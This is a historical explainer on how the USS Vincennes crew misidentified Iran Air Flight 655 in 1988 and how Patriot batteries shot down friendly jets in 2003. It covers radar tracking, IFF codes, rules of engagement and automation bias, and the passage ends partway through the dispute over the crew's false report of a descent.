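# The USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: how trained crews came to fire on false sensor evidence

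## How an air defence crew decides what a radar track is

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. The crew mistook the climbing airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them and fired two missiles. Some 290 people from six countries were on board, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and all of them died.

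Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, killed three airmen on their own side. Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March local time), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. CBS News reported that a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet went down near Karbala in Iraq on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile.

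Crews at the consoles cannot see the aircraft itself, so they rely on what reaches them through screens and headsets. In both years, trained crews fired on false evidence they received this way. How readily people do this, and whether an enemy could cause it deliberately, depends on how a crew works out what it is looking at.

### From radar echo to track

Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar, computer and missile system. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, which is a record with a number, a position, a course, a speed, an altitude and an identity label. The computer updates the track for as long as the radar keeps detecting the object. The operators sit in the combat information centre, the room where the ship displays its sensor data and officers direct the fight. When an operator selects a track, or "hooks" it in Navy terms, the figures appear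 on a small read-out at the console.

The captain and senior officers also have four large screens, each 42 inches square, that show each track as a symbol with a line for its direction and speed. In 1988 those screens could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, an officer had to compare successive altitude readings on a console or rely on a colleague's report.

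Ships also share tracks over a radio data link. Two ships that detect the same aircraft may at first give it different numbers. Their computers then have to match the duplicates, keep one number and drop the other.

None of this shows what the object is. The U.S. Department of Defense's investigators found that Vincennes's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who endorsed their work, added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

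A Patriot battery does much the same job from a group of trucks and trailers. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army manual, describes a radar that detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets, an engagement control station where the crew runs the battery, and eight launchers, each with four missiles of the older type or sixteen of the newer. A battalion centre links the batteries to one another and to the wider air picture. A battery that loses that link has to rely largely on its own radar.

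### Asking the aircraft who it is

The next step is to query the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer. An interrogator, usually paired with the radar, transmits at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder in the aircraft replies at 1,090. Both can work automatically. On 3 July 1988, Vincennes's computer was querying its tracks every minute without operator action.

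IFF works in modes, each of them a different question. *Identification Equipment*, from a US Navy training manual, gives the following scheme.

| Mode | Users | What the reply carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | One of 32 codes, for general identification or mission |
| 2 | Military | One of 4,096 codes, assigned to a particular aircraft or ship |
| 3 (also 3/A) | Military and civil | One of 4,096 codes, largely for air traffic control |
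| C | Military and civil | Altitude from the aircraft's own altimeter, in steps of 100 feet |
| 4 | Military | An encrypted answer that only confirms a friend |

Western forces have relied on Mode 4 since the 1960s, according to the manufacturer RTX. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* that Mode 5, the encrypted successor, addresses known shortcomings of Mode 4.

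An IFF reply in Modes 1, 2, 3 or C does not include the mode, so the interrogator has to keep a record of which mode it has just used. The reply also has no track number, so the equipment or a person has to match it to a track by range and bearing. The antenna also picks up replies to other interrogators, which naval crews call "fruit" and try to filter out.

A missing reply is even harder to interpret. Under the Navy manual, crews class an aircraft that does not answer as either "unknown" or "hostile". Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) lets friends announce themselves but does not detect enemies, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *IFF secondary radar standards* points out. An ordinary airliner cannot answer in Mode 1, 2 or 4. A military aircraft's transponder may have failed without the crew knowing, as the Ministry of Defence concluded had happened on the Tornado. The unit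 sending the query may also lack the current codes.

The US Navy has taught its officers about this weakness. A 1991 training text, quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), warns that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises sending friendly aircraft to the contact. It then says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse and does not make the lack of a reply any better as evidence.

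A reply can also mislead. The U.S. Department of Defense's investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft had replied in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes flew along commercial air routes. So a ship's crew did not take a civil code on a civil route as proof that an aircraft was civilian.

### Label and warning

Kahn and colleagues explain that on both Aegis and Patriot, an operator can assign a track's identity by hand, or the computer can assign it using preset rules about location, speed and IFF. Patriot's computer also identifies missiles by their flight profile, using rules that mattered greatly in 2003.

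A track's label sometimes comes from a standing rule rather than an assessment of the aircraft. In the Gulf in 1988, a standing order required crews to mark every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military airfield, so an Airbus on a scheduled flight and an F-14 on patrol got the same initial label. On a screen, that label looks like a result from the ship's sensors, although it records only where the aircraft took off.

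Then someone calls the aircraft on the radio. US ships in the Gulf used two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. The operator read out the aircraft's course, speed and altitude from the console, asked its intentions and, if it kept coming, told it to turn away. This works only if the pilot is listening and realises that the call is for that aircraft. U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft was being called. Each ship also had only one radio for the civil band, which it kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour or more.

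Obeying a warship's instructions could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. British Airways Flight 147 answered, turned as the ship directed, and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

If radio calls failed, the orders in the Gulf listed further steps, including locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares and firing warning shots. Commercial aircraft do not normally carry equipment to alert the pilot to a radar lock. A Patriot crew that believes it is facing a missile cannot rely on warnings, because a missile has no pilot to warn.

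### Who may fire

Rules of engagement are orders that define when a unit may open fire. The 1988 rules for the Gulf required a crew to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it. The only exception was an aircraft committing a hostile act or demonstrating hostile intent.

This exception is large because a crew acting under it does not have to know what the aircraft is, only what it seems about to do. A false report that an aircraft is diving can therefore matter as much as a false report that it is a fighter. The orders also told crews to expect a suicide attack from a craft that "appears to be operating in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack", so an aircraft behaving like an airliner gave them little assurance that it was harmless.

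The commander on the scene made the judgement whenever there was no time to consult superiors. Vincennes's radar first detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13. A hostile aircraft on the same path at 360 knots, or six nautical miles a minute, would have been within missile range in under six minutes. A crew spends much of that time gathering information about the aircraft.

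After an Iraqi aircraft struck the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, commanders received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. One Gulf order read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The general rules for US forces follow the same principle. The 2005 edition, which the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) has released in redacted form, makes unit self-defence an obligation as well as a right. Under it, commanders "at any level" may judge whether an attack is imminent, which does not necessarily mean immediate. Before firing at something in the air, they should also consider that identification is difficult, that civilian aircraft may be present, and that the aircraft's crew may be lost, in distress or hijacked.

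That text is later than both episodes; the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) notes that it revised editions of 1994 and 2000. But self-defence was already the ground for firing on the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. As "perceived" implies, the right to fire depends on what the crew has reason to believe, and that reason can come from false evidence.

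Launching is also a shared task. Aboard Vincennes, only the captain or the tactical action officer, who ran the fight on the captain's behalf, could release weapons. Operators assigned the target and selected the missiles, the captain turned a key, and the system launched them.

Both Aegis and Patriot can do more than this by themselves. In one setting, the computer picks out the threatening tracks and a person gives the order to fire. In another, the computer fires at any track that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described this arrangement as automated operation with human "override". Instead of deciding whether to fire, the operator has to find a reason to stop the system before the missile launches.

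### Three ways the evidence can be false

A crew can end up with a false belief about a track in three ways, which the invented examples here illustrate.

- **Misread display.** The machine shows correct data and the operator reports something else: the console gives a speed of 300 knots and the operator calls out 500.
- **Misattributed data.** The data are correct but belong to another object: two aircraft pass close together, one sends a military code, and the console shows that code beside the other.
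- **Misclassified track.** The machine itself gives the object a false identity: the computer labels a low-flying crop-duster a cruise missile.

The later sections test each shootdown against these three kinds of error, which are caught in different ways. A second person looking at the same screen would catch a misread display, but would see the same wrong classification on a misclassified track. Catching a misclassified track takes evidence from another source, such as another radar, a flight plan or a voice on the radio. To catch misattributed data, the crew has to ask whether the code belongs to this aircraft, and a crew in a hurry may not think to ask because the code itself is genuine.

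### Automation bias and ordinary expectation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect instruction from the machine. Firing at a friendly aircraft because the computer classifies it as a missile would be an error of commission. It would also show automation bias only if the crew had another source of evidence and time to consult it, since otherwise they could rely only on the machine.

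Crews form expectations from briefings and from what they have seen in previous weeks, and they interpret new evidence in light of those expectations. This is often reasonable, but how reasonable depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the objects a system detects.

In the Gulf in 1988, two base rates suggested opposite conclusions about whether an aircraft was likely to be military. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in one week that July, so a lot of the air traffic was harmless. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense's investigation, US ships issued 150 challenges between 2 June and 2 July, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial ones. A crew relying on the record of challenges would expect any aircraft it was challenging to be military.

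Crew members can expect something so strongly that they perceive the data on their screens as fitting it, even when the data do not. The 1988 investigation called this scenario fulfilment.

Distinguishing automation bias from expectation requires knowing what the console showed. If it showed a climb and the operator reported a dive, automation bias cannot explain the report, because the operator was not following the machine. If it showed a missile and the crew fired on that track, automation bias might explain the shot. The two are hardest to distinguish when a false display confirms what the crew already feared, because the crew would be likely to fire under either explanation.

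## July 1988: seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The computers aboard Vincennes stored radar tracks, IFF replies and operators' button presses on magnetic tape, which left a good record of what the consoles showed. A courier took the tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, two days after the shootdown. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2009), Reuben Pitts led the team that analysed the data for Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation. The head of Dahlgren's Aegis office told the investigators that the data were "as good as any" his analysts had worked with.

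The aircraft's movements and the radio warnings are well established, but the account of what people said to each other in the combat information centre relies largely on what they remembered over the sixteen days after the shootdown. The ship taped its outside radio circuits, but the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one on which operators reported to the captain. The analysts also could not extract data from the display system, so they could not tell what the captain and the two officers beside him had selected on their consoles.

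Times below are in GMT. The ship's clocks were three hours ahead.

### What the crew expected to see

Captain Will Rogers and his crew had begun their first Gulf patrol on 1 June and had never been in combat before 3 July. The U.S. Department of Defense listed the 1987 attack on USS Stark as one factor in Rogers's decision to fire. More recent events also gave him reason to expect an attack.

On 25 June, Iran moved at least one and possibly three F-14s from Bushehr to Bandar Abbas. The next day, the US command in the Gulf told its ships that the move was unprecedented. F-14s then patrolled from Bandar Abbas every day up to 2 July. US ships had challenged no Iranian F-14s in the first half of June, but they challenged seven in the weeks before the shootdown. On 2 July, the cruiser USS Halsey warned one away.

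It was uncertain whether an Iranian F-14 could do much harm to a cruiser. The F-14 was a fighter, and Iran had bought it without weapons for attacking ships. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that there was no intelligence that Iran had added such weapons. Analysts thought it possible because Iran had adapted other American aircraft in ways their makers never intended. The ship's briefings mentioned bombs and Maverick missiles.

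The command had also warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend and expected Iran to retaliate for recent Iraqi victories. There was a precedent from 18 April, when Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas while US and Iranian ships fought in the same waters. The F-4s that threatened US units answered no IFF queries all day.

So the crew had a reason to connect any takeoff from Bandar Abbas with a battle at sea, and by 06:47 they were fighting one. At 06:15 the ship's helicopter had reported fire from Iranian gunboats. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats at 06:43, and the action took the cruiser into Iranian territorial waters. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the after gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the combat information centre.

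An Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 60 miles to the west was also a concern, because it was in a good position to pass targeting information to an attacker. Vincennes challenged it by radio at 06:48. The P-3's crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay clear.

### Who told the captain what

Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf. The tactical action officer ran the fight against the boats. The officer in charge of the air picture, call sign "Golf Whiskey", sat to Rogers's left. He was Rogers's main adviser on air threats, and he also had to talk by radio to the Bahrain headquarters of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander.

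Another officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, was usually responsible for much of the ship's air defence. On 3 July the coordinator had not finished qualifying for the role, and the new arrangement left him working largely as a console operator. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later wrote that this removed a double check on the information coming from the operators.

Two of those operators matter most here: the identification supervisor, who worked out what each track was, and the tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture up to date and called out changes. Their reports went to Golf Whiskey and the captain over an internal voice circuit meant for a handful of senior people, but many others had plugged into it. The circuit was so heavily loaded that the crew had to switch between it and a spare, and speakers did not always use the standard form of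 call.

Rogers told the investigators that he did not usually work from his own console read-out, because the operators were better trained to read one. His screen and selected track stayed on the gunboats. The large screens showed no live altitude, so he depended on spoken reports to learn whether the aircraft was climbing.

The large screens also showed the air route poorly. Golf Whiskey's display drew it as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide at that point. Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept to the centre, and he considered it suspicious that this aircraft was three or four miles to one side, though it never left the corridor.

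### 06:47: a late departure

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 06:47. The tower had cleared its pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, to climb to 14,000 feet and had given him the Mode 3 code 6760. It did not tell him about the battle under his route, although controllers at Bandar Abbas had warned airliners of fighting before.

Vincennes's radar detected the aircraft almost at once, when it was over the runway at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles from the ship. The computer read the code correctly as 6760 and opened track 4474. When the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the standing order required.

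Memories already differ from the tapes at this point. The identification supervisor and an air controller at another console both recalled a Mode 3 code of 6675, but the tapes showed 6760 from takeoff to impact. The investigators attributed the difference to imperfect recall, but the wrong number still went into the ship's report that afternoon.

At 06:48 GMT the aircraft was 44 miles away and climbing through 2,500 feet. The identification supervisor looked for it in the commercial timetable at his console. The US command had first sent its ships airline schedules five days earlier. Those schedules listed Flight 655 for Sundays and Tuesdays at 09:50 Iranian time (06:20 GMT), and 3 July was a Sunday.

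The check of the flight schedule turned up nothing. Cox blames the darkness of the room, confusion over time zones and the flight's late departure. When the airliner took off, clocks at the airport read 10:17 and clocks aboard ship read 09:47, so a reader had to convert the time and then allow for a delay. Bandar Abbas had no other civil departure scheduled until 12:40. A takeoff half an hour after the scheduled time of the only morning flight was poor evidence that the aircraft was military, but when the search failed, the crew lost what might have been the easiest way to identify it.

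In the same minute the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles to the north-east, reported the aircraft over the data link as track 4131. Vincennes's computer correctly matched this track to its own, 4474, and adopted Sides's number. The number 4474 was soon assigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, and this reuse became one proposed explanation for the false report that track 4131 was descending.

### 06:50: a code from the airfield

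The computer queried aircraft automatically, but the identification supervisor could also query one by hand, using a separate unit called the remote control indicator. This unit showed replies from one patch of sky or ground, which the operator chose by setting a "range gate". Unlike the computer, it did not necessarily attach those replies to a track.

The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, with the range gate set over the airfield, and kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate stayed near the runway as the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, so any transponder still on the ground there could answer the query.

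The curve of the earth would normally block the signal from a transponder on the ground at that distance. But that morning the air near the sea had formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves and carries them well beyond their usual range. The tapes confirmed that the duct was extending the range of Vincennes's radar, and specialists who studied the weather data concluded that it would have extended the range of IFF signals too.

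The supervisor's unit showed a reply in military Mode 2 with the code 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. The supervisor announced to all stations on the internal circuit that the aircraft was a possible F-14.

The Mode 2 code was probably genuine, but it came from another aircraft and was misattributed to the airliner. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment, and when the computer queried the airliner's track, it received only Mode 3. Nobody has established which aircraft sent the code. Cox thinks an F-14 on the ground is most likely, while the investigators said only that it could have been any of the military aircraft at the field, including a C-130 transport or an F-4.

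Within seconds, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode 3. This should have raised doubts about the first reading, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so it did not rule out an F-14, and nobody withdrew the label. Crist found that the Mode 2 signal had appeared only once, though one operator remembered seeing it again at 20 miles, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that there may have been two readings.

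The label also seemed to have a second source, because several people believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14 taking off. The operator there denied this. Fogarty thought the room probably had raised the first alert, but added that it made little difference whether it had, because the people in the combat information centre believed so. When the Mode 2 code appeared, it seemed to confirm something they had already heard. Golf Whiskey later also counted it as support that the room had sent nothing to contradict the identification.

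An operator then typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. Anyone who looked at it saw the identification but not the single reading it was based on.

Crowe argued that the mistake was not critical because, without it, the track would have remained an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He may be right about the rules, but he understates the mistake's effect on the decision to fire. Rogers gave the Mode 2 report as one of his reasons for firing, and Less's headquarters gave the F-14 identification as one of its reasons for agreeing.

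### 06:51: the label spreads

At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, Golf Whiskey told Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. Admiral Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

He had no way to check the identification. The data link on his flagship was not working. Neither Elmer Montgomery, about five miles from Vincennes, nor the early-warning plane from the carrier USS Forrestal ever had the aircraft on radar. Only Vincennes and Sides were tracking it.

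The radio calls show that only some of the crew identified the aircraft as a fighter. In the same minute, one Vincennes operator called it an "Iranian fighter" on the military distress frequency and another called it an "unidentified aircraft" on the civil one. Both correctly gave its altitude as 7,000 feet.

One officer questioned the identification. He watched the aircraft rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to the captain and Golf Whiskey. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label. The officer based his suggestion on the climb, which anyone at a console could have confirmed, but the investigators' time line does not show anyone following it up. The ship was having its gun trouble at the time.

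### 06:52: Rogers holds his fire

Rogers did not shoot when the aircraft came within 20 miles. Crist wrote that Rogers held off because the ship's receivers had picked up no F-14 radar signals.

The lack of radar signals from the aircraft did not show whether it was an F-14 or an airliner. An F-14 could fly with its radar off, which crews called "cold nose", and Rogers knew this. The Airbus carried a weather radar that might have identified it as an airliner, but no ship detected that either. The investigators thought the ships had probably missed it because the radar's beam was narrow and the aircraft was climbing with its nose up.

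The aircraft's speed did little to show whether it was an F-14 or an airliner. Iranian F-14s had flown patrols at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370. The aircraft was flying at about 360 knots at this point and about 380 a minute later.

Rogers ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar as a warning, but the tapes suggest that they had not done so by the time he decided to fire. The operator responsible pressed the request button more than 20 times, but the computer rejected the requests because his superiors had not completed the authorisation. The first illuminator was assigned to the track only after Rogers had turned the firing key. Golf Whiskey nonetheless remembered the aircraft appearing to veer towards Elmer Montgomery after the order, and took this as a sign of hostile intent.

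### 06:53: a climb reported as a dive

Up to this point the captain had been getting correct ranges and altitudes. At about 06:53:45, with the aircraft 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator reported its altitude as 11,000 feet, which matches the tapes. Then, between 15 and 12 miles, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. By his own account, he repeated the warning whenever the circuit was free because he was afraid that the gunfight would distract his superiors. Others recalled that he ended up shouting.

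The aircraft was still climbing. The table compares the altitudes recorded on the tapes with those the crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards. All are from the U.S. Department of Defense timeline.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What people said or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | Two recorded radio warnings gave 7,000; one operator later recalled 8,000 and descending |
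| 25 | 8,400 | The operator on the military distress frequency later recalled 12,000 |
| 20 | About 10,000 | A recorded radio warning gave 10,000; two operators later recalled a descent |
| 15 | 11,000 | The information coordinator recalled 11,000; an air controller recalled 7,700 |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | The information coordinator recalled 10,000 and falling; another operator recalled 7,800 |
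| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | Two operators recalled 7,000 |

Between 06:49 and 06:52, operators aboard Vincennes read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in recorded radio warnings. Several people in the same room later remembered the aircraft diving from 20 miles or further out, although their colleagues had been announcing a climb.

Some of what the crew later remembered probably happened after the missiles hit. An air controller was sure he had noted an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. The investigators found that the aircraft was at this altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

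On this evidence, the coordinator misread a display when he reported a descent. Why he did so is disputed. Crowe noted that three others in the room supported him but may not have reached the conclusion independently.

Golf Whiskey told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending. He did not look at the read-out on his own console, which would have shown it climbing. He told the investigators that he knew the people making the reports and had found them reliable: "I had no reason to doubt them."

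Rogers now believed that an F-14 was diving at his ship, speeding up and ignoring every call. The aircraft was already within Maverick range, and he thought his own defensive missiles were less effective inside 10 miles. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

Meanwhile, the officer who had to assign the weapon kept pressing "engage" when the computer prompted him to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. At about 06:54, Rezaian told Bandar Abbas that he was passing 12,000 feet. The ship fired two missiles, starting at 06:54:22. The first hit the airliner at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet, while it was flying at 383 knots and still climbing.

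Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from the first radar detection to the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time and, by Crist's estimate, had less than a minute to make his final choice. According to Crowe's endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, the first mention of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

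That is very little time to check a report, though reading an altitude twice takes only a few seconds. It is harder to say how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and silent. Crist thought that Golf Whiskey's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers called it one piece of information among many. But Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system.

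### How many warnings, and who could hear them

Accounts of the shootdown differ on the number of radio warnings. Fogarty's summary lists nine, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Cox gives seven military and three civil warnings. UPI (1988) reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that ran its own inquiry, counted seven military and four civil.

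A warning from USS Sides explains most of the disagreement over the number of warnings on the civil frequency. The time line shows three from Vincennes, at 06:50, 06:51 and 06:52, and one from Sides at 06:53. Fogarty and the UN agency counted all four, while Cox's count of three matches the number that Vincennes sent.

The two extra military warnings are harder to account for. The time line lists only five, all from Vincennes. Sides was also calling the aircraft on both frequencies, according to its captain, so the higher figure may include some of its calls. The UN agency found that Flight 655 had no equipment to receive the military distress frequency, so the pilots could not have heard any of the seven military warnings the agency counted. Crowe gave the same number when he told reporters that the aircraft had ignored seven warnings.

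So at most four warnings could have reached the cockpit. Iran Air told its crews to listen to the civil distress frequency at all times, and Rezaian's crew knew of the instruction. The investigators thought Rezaian probably was not listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers. Nobody can now establish whether he heard anything. Reception is also uncertain, since the British ship HMS Beaver recorded the calls but an Italian warship in the same part of the strait did not hear them.

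Even if the pilot was listening, he might not have known that the warnings were for him. According to the Navy's report to the UN agency, cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, only one call was clear enough that he could not have mistaken it for a warning to another aircraft. Sides made that call about 40 seconds before the launch. The time line describes it as addressed to an aircraft using the airliner's Mode 3 code. If Sides read out the code, the pilot could have checked it against his transponder.

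Vincennes's operator on the civil frequency was about to send another warning when he heard the missiles go.

### The view from USS Sides

David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft with similar information. His ship had its own radar contact and exchanged tracks with Vincennes over the data link. He first heard the aircraft described as an F-14 because the crew of Vincennes had called it one.

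He told the U.S. Naval Institute that he saw the aircraft on the console at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether it was transmitting on radar and learned that it was not. He then had his fire-control radar pointed at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but this one kept climbing.

Carlson decided the aircraft was not a threat. "He's climbing. He's slow. I don't see any radar emissions," he recalled telling his tactical action officer. He added that it was well within range of his missiles and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

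Cox writes that Carlson assessed the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. But by Carlson's own account, he thought it was harmless and was still thinking of it as an F-14 when Rogers announced that he would shoot. Carlson's operators aboard Sides did recognise an airliner. One read a Mode 3 code in the 6700s and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and took the aircraft for the "Hajj flight", the crews' name for Iran Air's regular service on that route. Another recalled that they had told the tactical action officer, but that officer did not remember hearing it, and the identification never reached Carlson.

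Accounts differ on when Carlson's crew identified the aircraft as commercial. Carlson remembered learning of the commercial code only after the missiles had been fired, and the Naval Institute's account has his operators discovering it at virtually the same instant as the launch. The investigators' time line places the "Hajj flight" assessment at 06:51 and has people shouting about a commercial aircraft at 06:53. If the time line is right, someone on Carlson's ship had correctly identified the aircraft two or three minutes before Rogers fired. This remains uncertain because the investigators had to estimate some of the times from witnesses' memories.

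Carlson could still have told Rogers that he saw no threat. When he heard that Vincennes meant to fire, he asked those around him what Rogers was doing and went through the evidence again. The aircraft was now at about 7,000 feet and still climbing. Then he began to doubt himself. Because Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard, he thought Rogers "must know something I don't know."

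In fact Vincennes had no better information about the aircraft's height or code than Sides did. Carlson did not know that Rogers would be told the aircraft was diving. He was also judging from a safer position. The aircraft's course would take it past Sides and almost directly over Vincennes, and he dismissed it partly because it would not come close to his own ship.

Carlson wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine the following year that he had "wondered aloud in disbelief" but had not thought to push for another look at the IFF, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He later accepted some responsibility for this. He said that if he had questioned the identification and his operators had come forward with what they knew, he might have called Rogers to say that the aircraft looked commercial. Instead, they told him just after the launch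 that Vincennes had shot down an airliner.

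## 1988 to 2018: the dispute over why the crew got it wrong

The crew's false readings became the official account before anyone had checked them against the tapes. At 07:19 GMT on 3 July, about 25 minutes after the missiles hit, Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. Admiral Less's headquarters sent this up the chain as a confirmed kill. By 14:45 the headquarters was calling the aircraft a probable F-14, and the same message noted that Iran Air 655 was overdue at Dubai. Even so, a Vincennes report in the U.S. Department of Defense file, timed at 16:30, described a fighter at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending a military code.

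Admiral Crowe gave reporters much the same account at the Pentagon that day, describing an aircraft outside the commercial air corridor, descending and heading for the ship at about 450 knots. Rear Admiral Fogarty's investigation, which the Secretary of Defense approved on 19 August, contradicted him on each point.

| First account | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Outside the air corridor | 3.37 nautical miles from the centre line of a corridor 20 miles wide |
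| Descending, last seen at 7,800 feet | Climbing from takeoff until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet |
| 445 to 450 knots | Never more than about 385 knots |
| Sending military Mode 2, code 1100 | Sending only Mode 3, code 6760 |

After these corrections, only the airliner's course and its silence still looked like those of an attacker, and the dispute turned to why the crew had made its mistakes. The investigators had a good explanation for the military code, which probably came from an aircraft at Bandar Abbas, but not for the reported descent. Crowe called the report of a descent "by far the most puzzling mistake", and there have been three competing explanations for it since.

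### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty saw that the crew's memories differed from the tapes and asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had ended on 19 July. His conclusions relied heavily on their analysis. He concluded that the tactical information coordinator, who called out changes in the air picture, had become convinced by the Mode 2 report that the aircraft was an F-14, and then appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator regarded the officer above him as inexperienced and weak and had taken the lead himself, so others accepted what he said.

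Under this explanation, the coordinator misread a correct display. General Crist, who endorsed the report, found this the most reasonable explanation available because the coordinator's own console would have shown the altitude steadily rising.

The crew's memories give it some support. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared 18 altitudes recalled by twelve crew members with those on the tapes. All six altitudes recalled for distances beyond 20 miles were too high. Of the ten for distances of 15 miles or less, nine were too low and one was right. People who had come to believe in a dive might well remember it as starting high and ending low. But the crew recalled these altitudes in the days after the shootdown, so they are weaker evidence of what the coordinator saw at his console.

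The timing is harder to explain. The coordinator heard the F-14 label at 06:50 but kept giving correct altitudes until about 06:53:45. If his expectation distorted what he saw, it did so only in the last half minute. Rising stress as the aircraft came closer may be the reason, but scenario fulfilment would fit an error at any other moment equally well. It explains the direction of the mistake but little about how he made it. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and he recommended the study of stress that led to the Navy's later research.

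### Range read as altitude

Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility. In the excitement, the coordinator might have mixed up the range and altitude on his read-out. Or he might have correctly called out only ranges, which his listeners on the voice circuit took for altitudes. Either way, the machine had the right altitude but the captain heard a wrong one.

The numbers fit a swap of range and altitude better than Fogarty's brief mention of it suggests. Crist described the coordinator's reports as a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. A swap would produce exactly that rate, because a drop in range from 11 miles to 10 would be reported as a drop in altitude from 11,000 feet to 10,000. The coordinator also remembered 10,000 feet at 10 miles, which was almost 3,000 feet too low but is exactly what a swap would produce.

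A swap of range and altitude would also explain why the error came so late. When the aircraft was 29 miles away at 7,000 feet, the two figures were hard to confuse. When it was between 15 and 10 miles away, its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were both between 10 and 15, so the wrong figure would not have sounded absurd.

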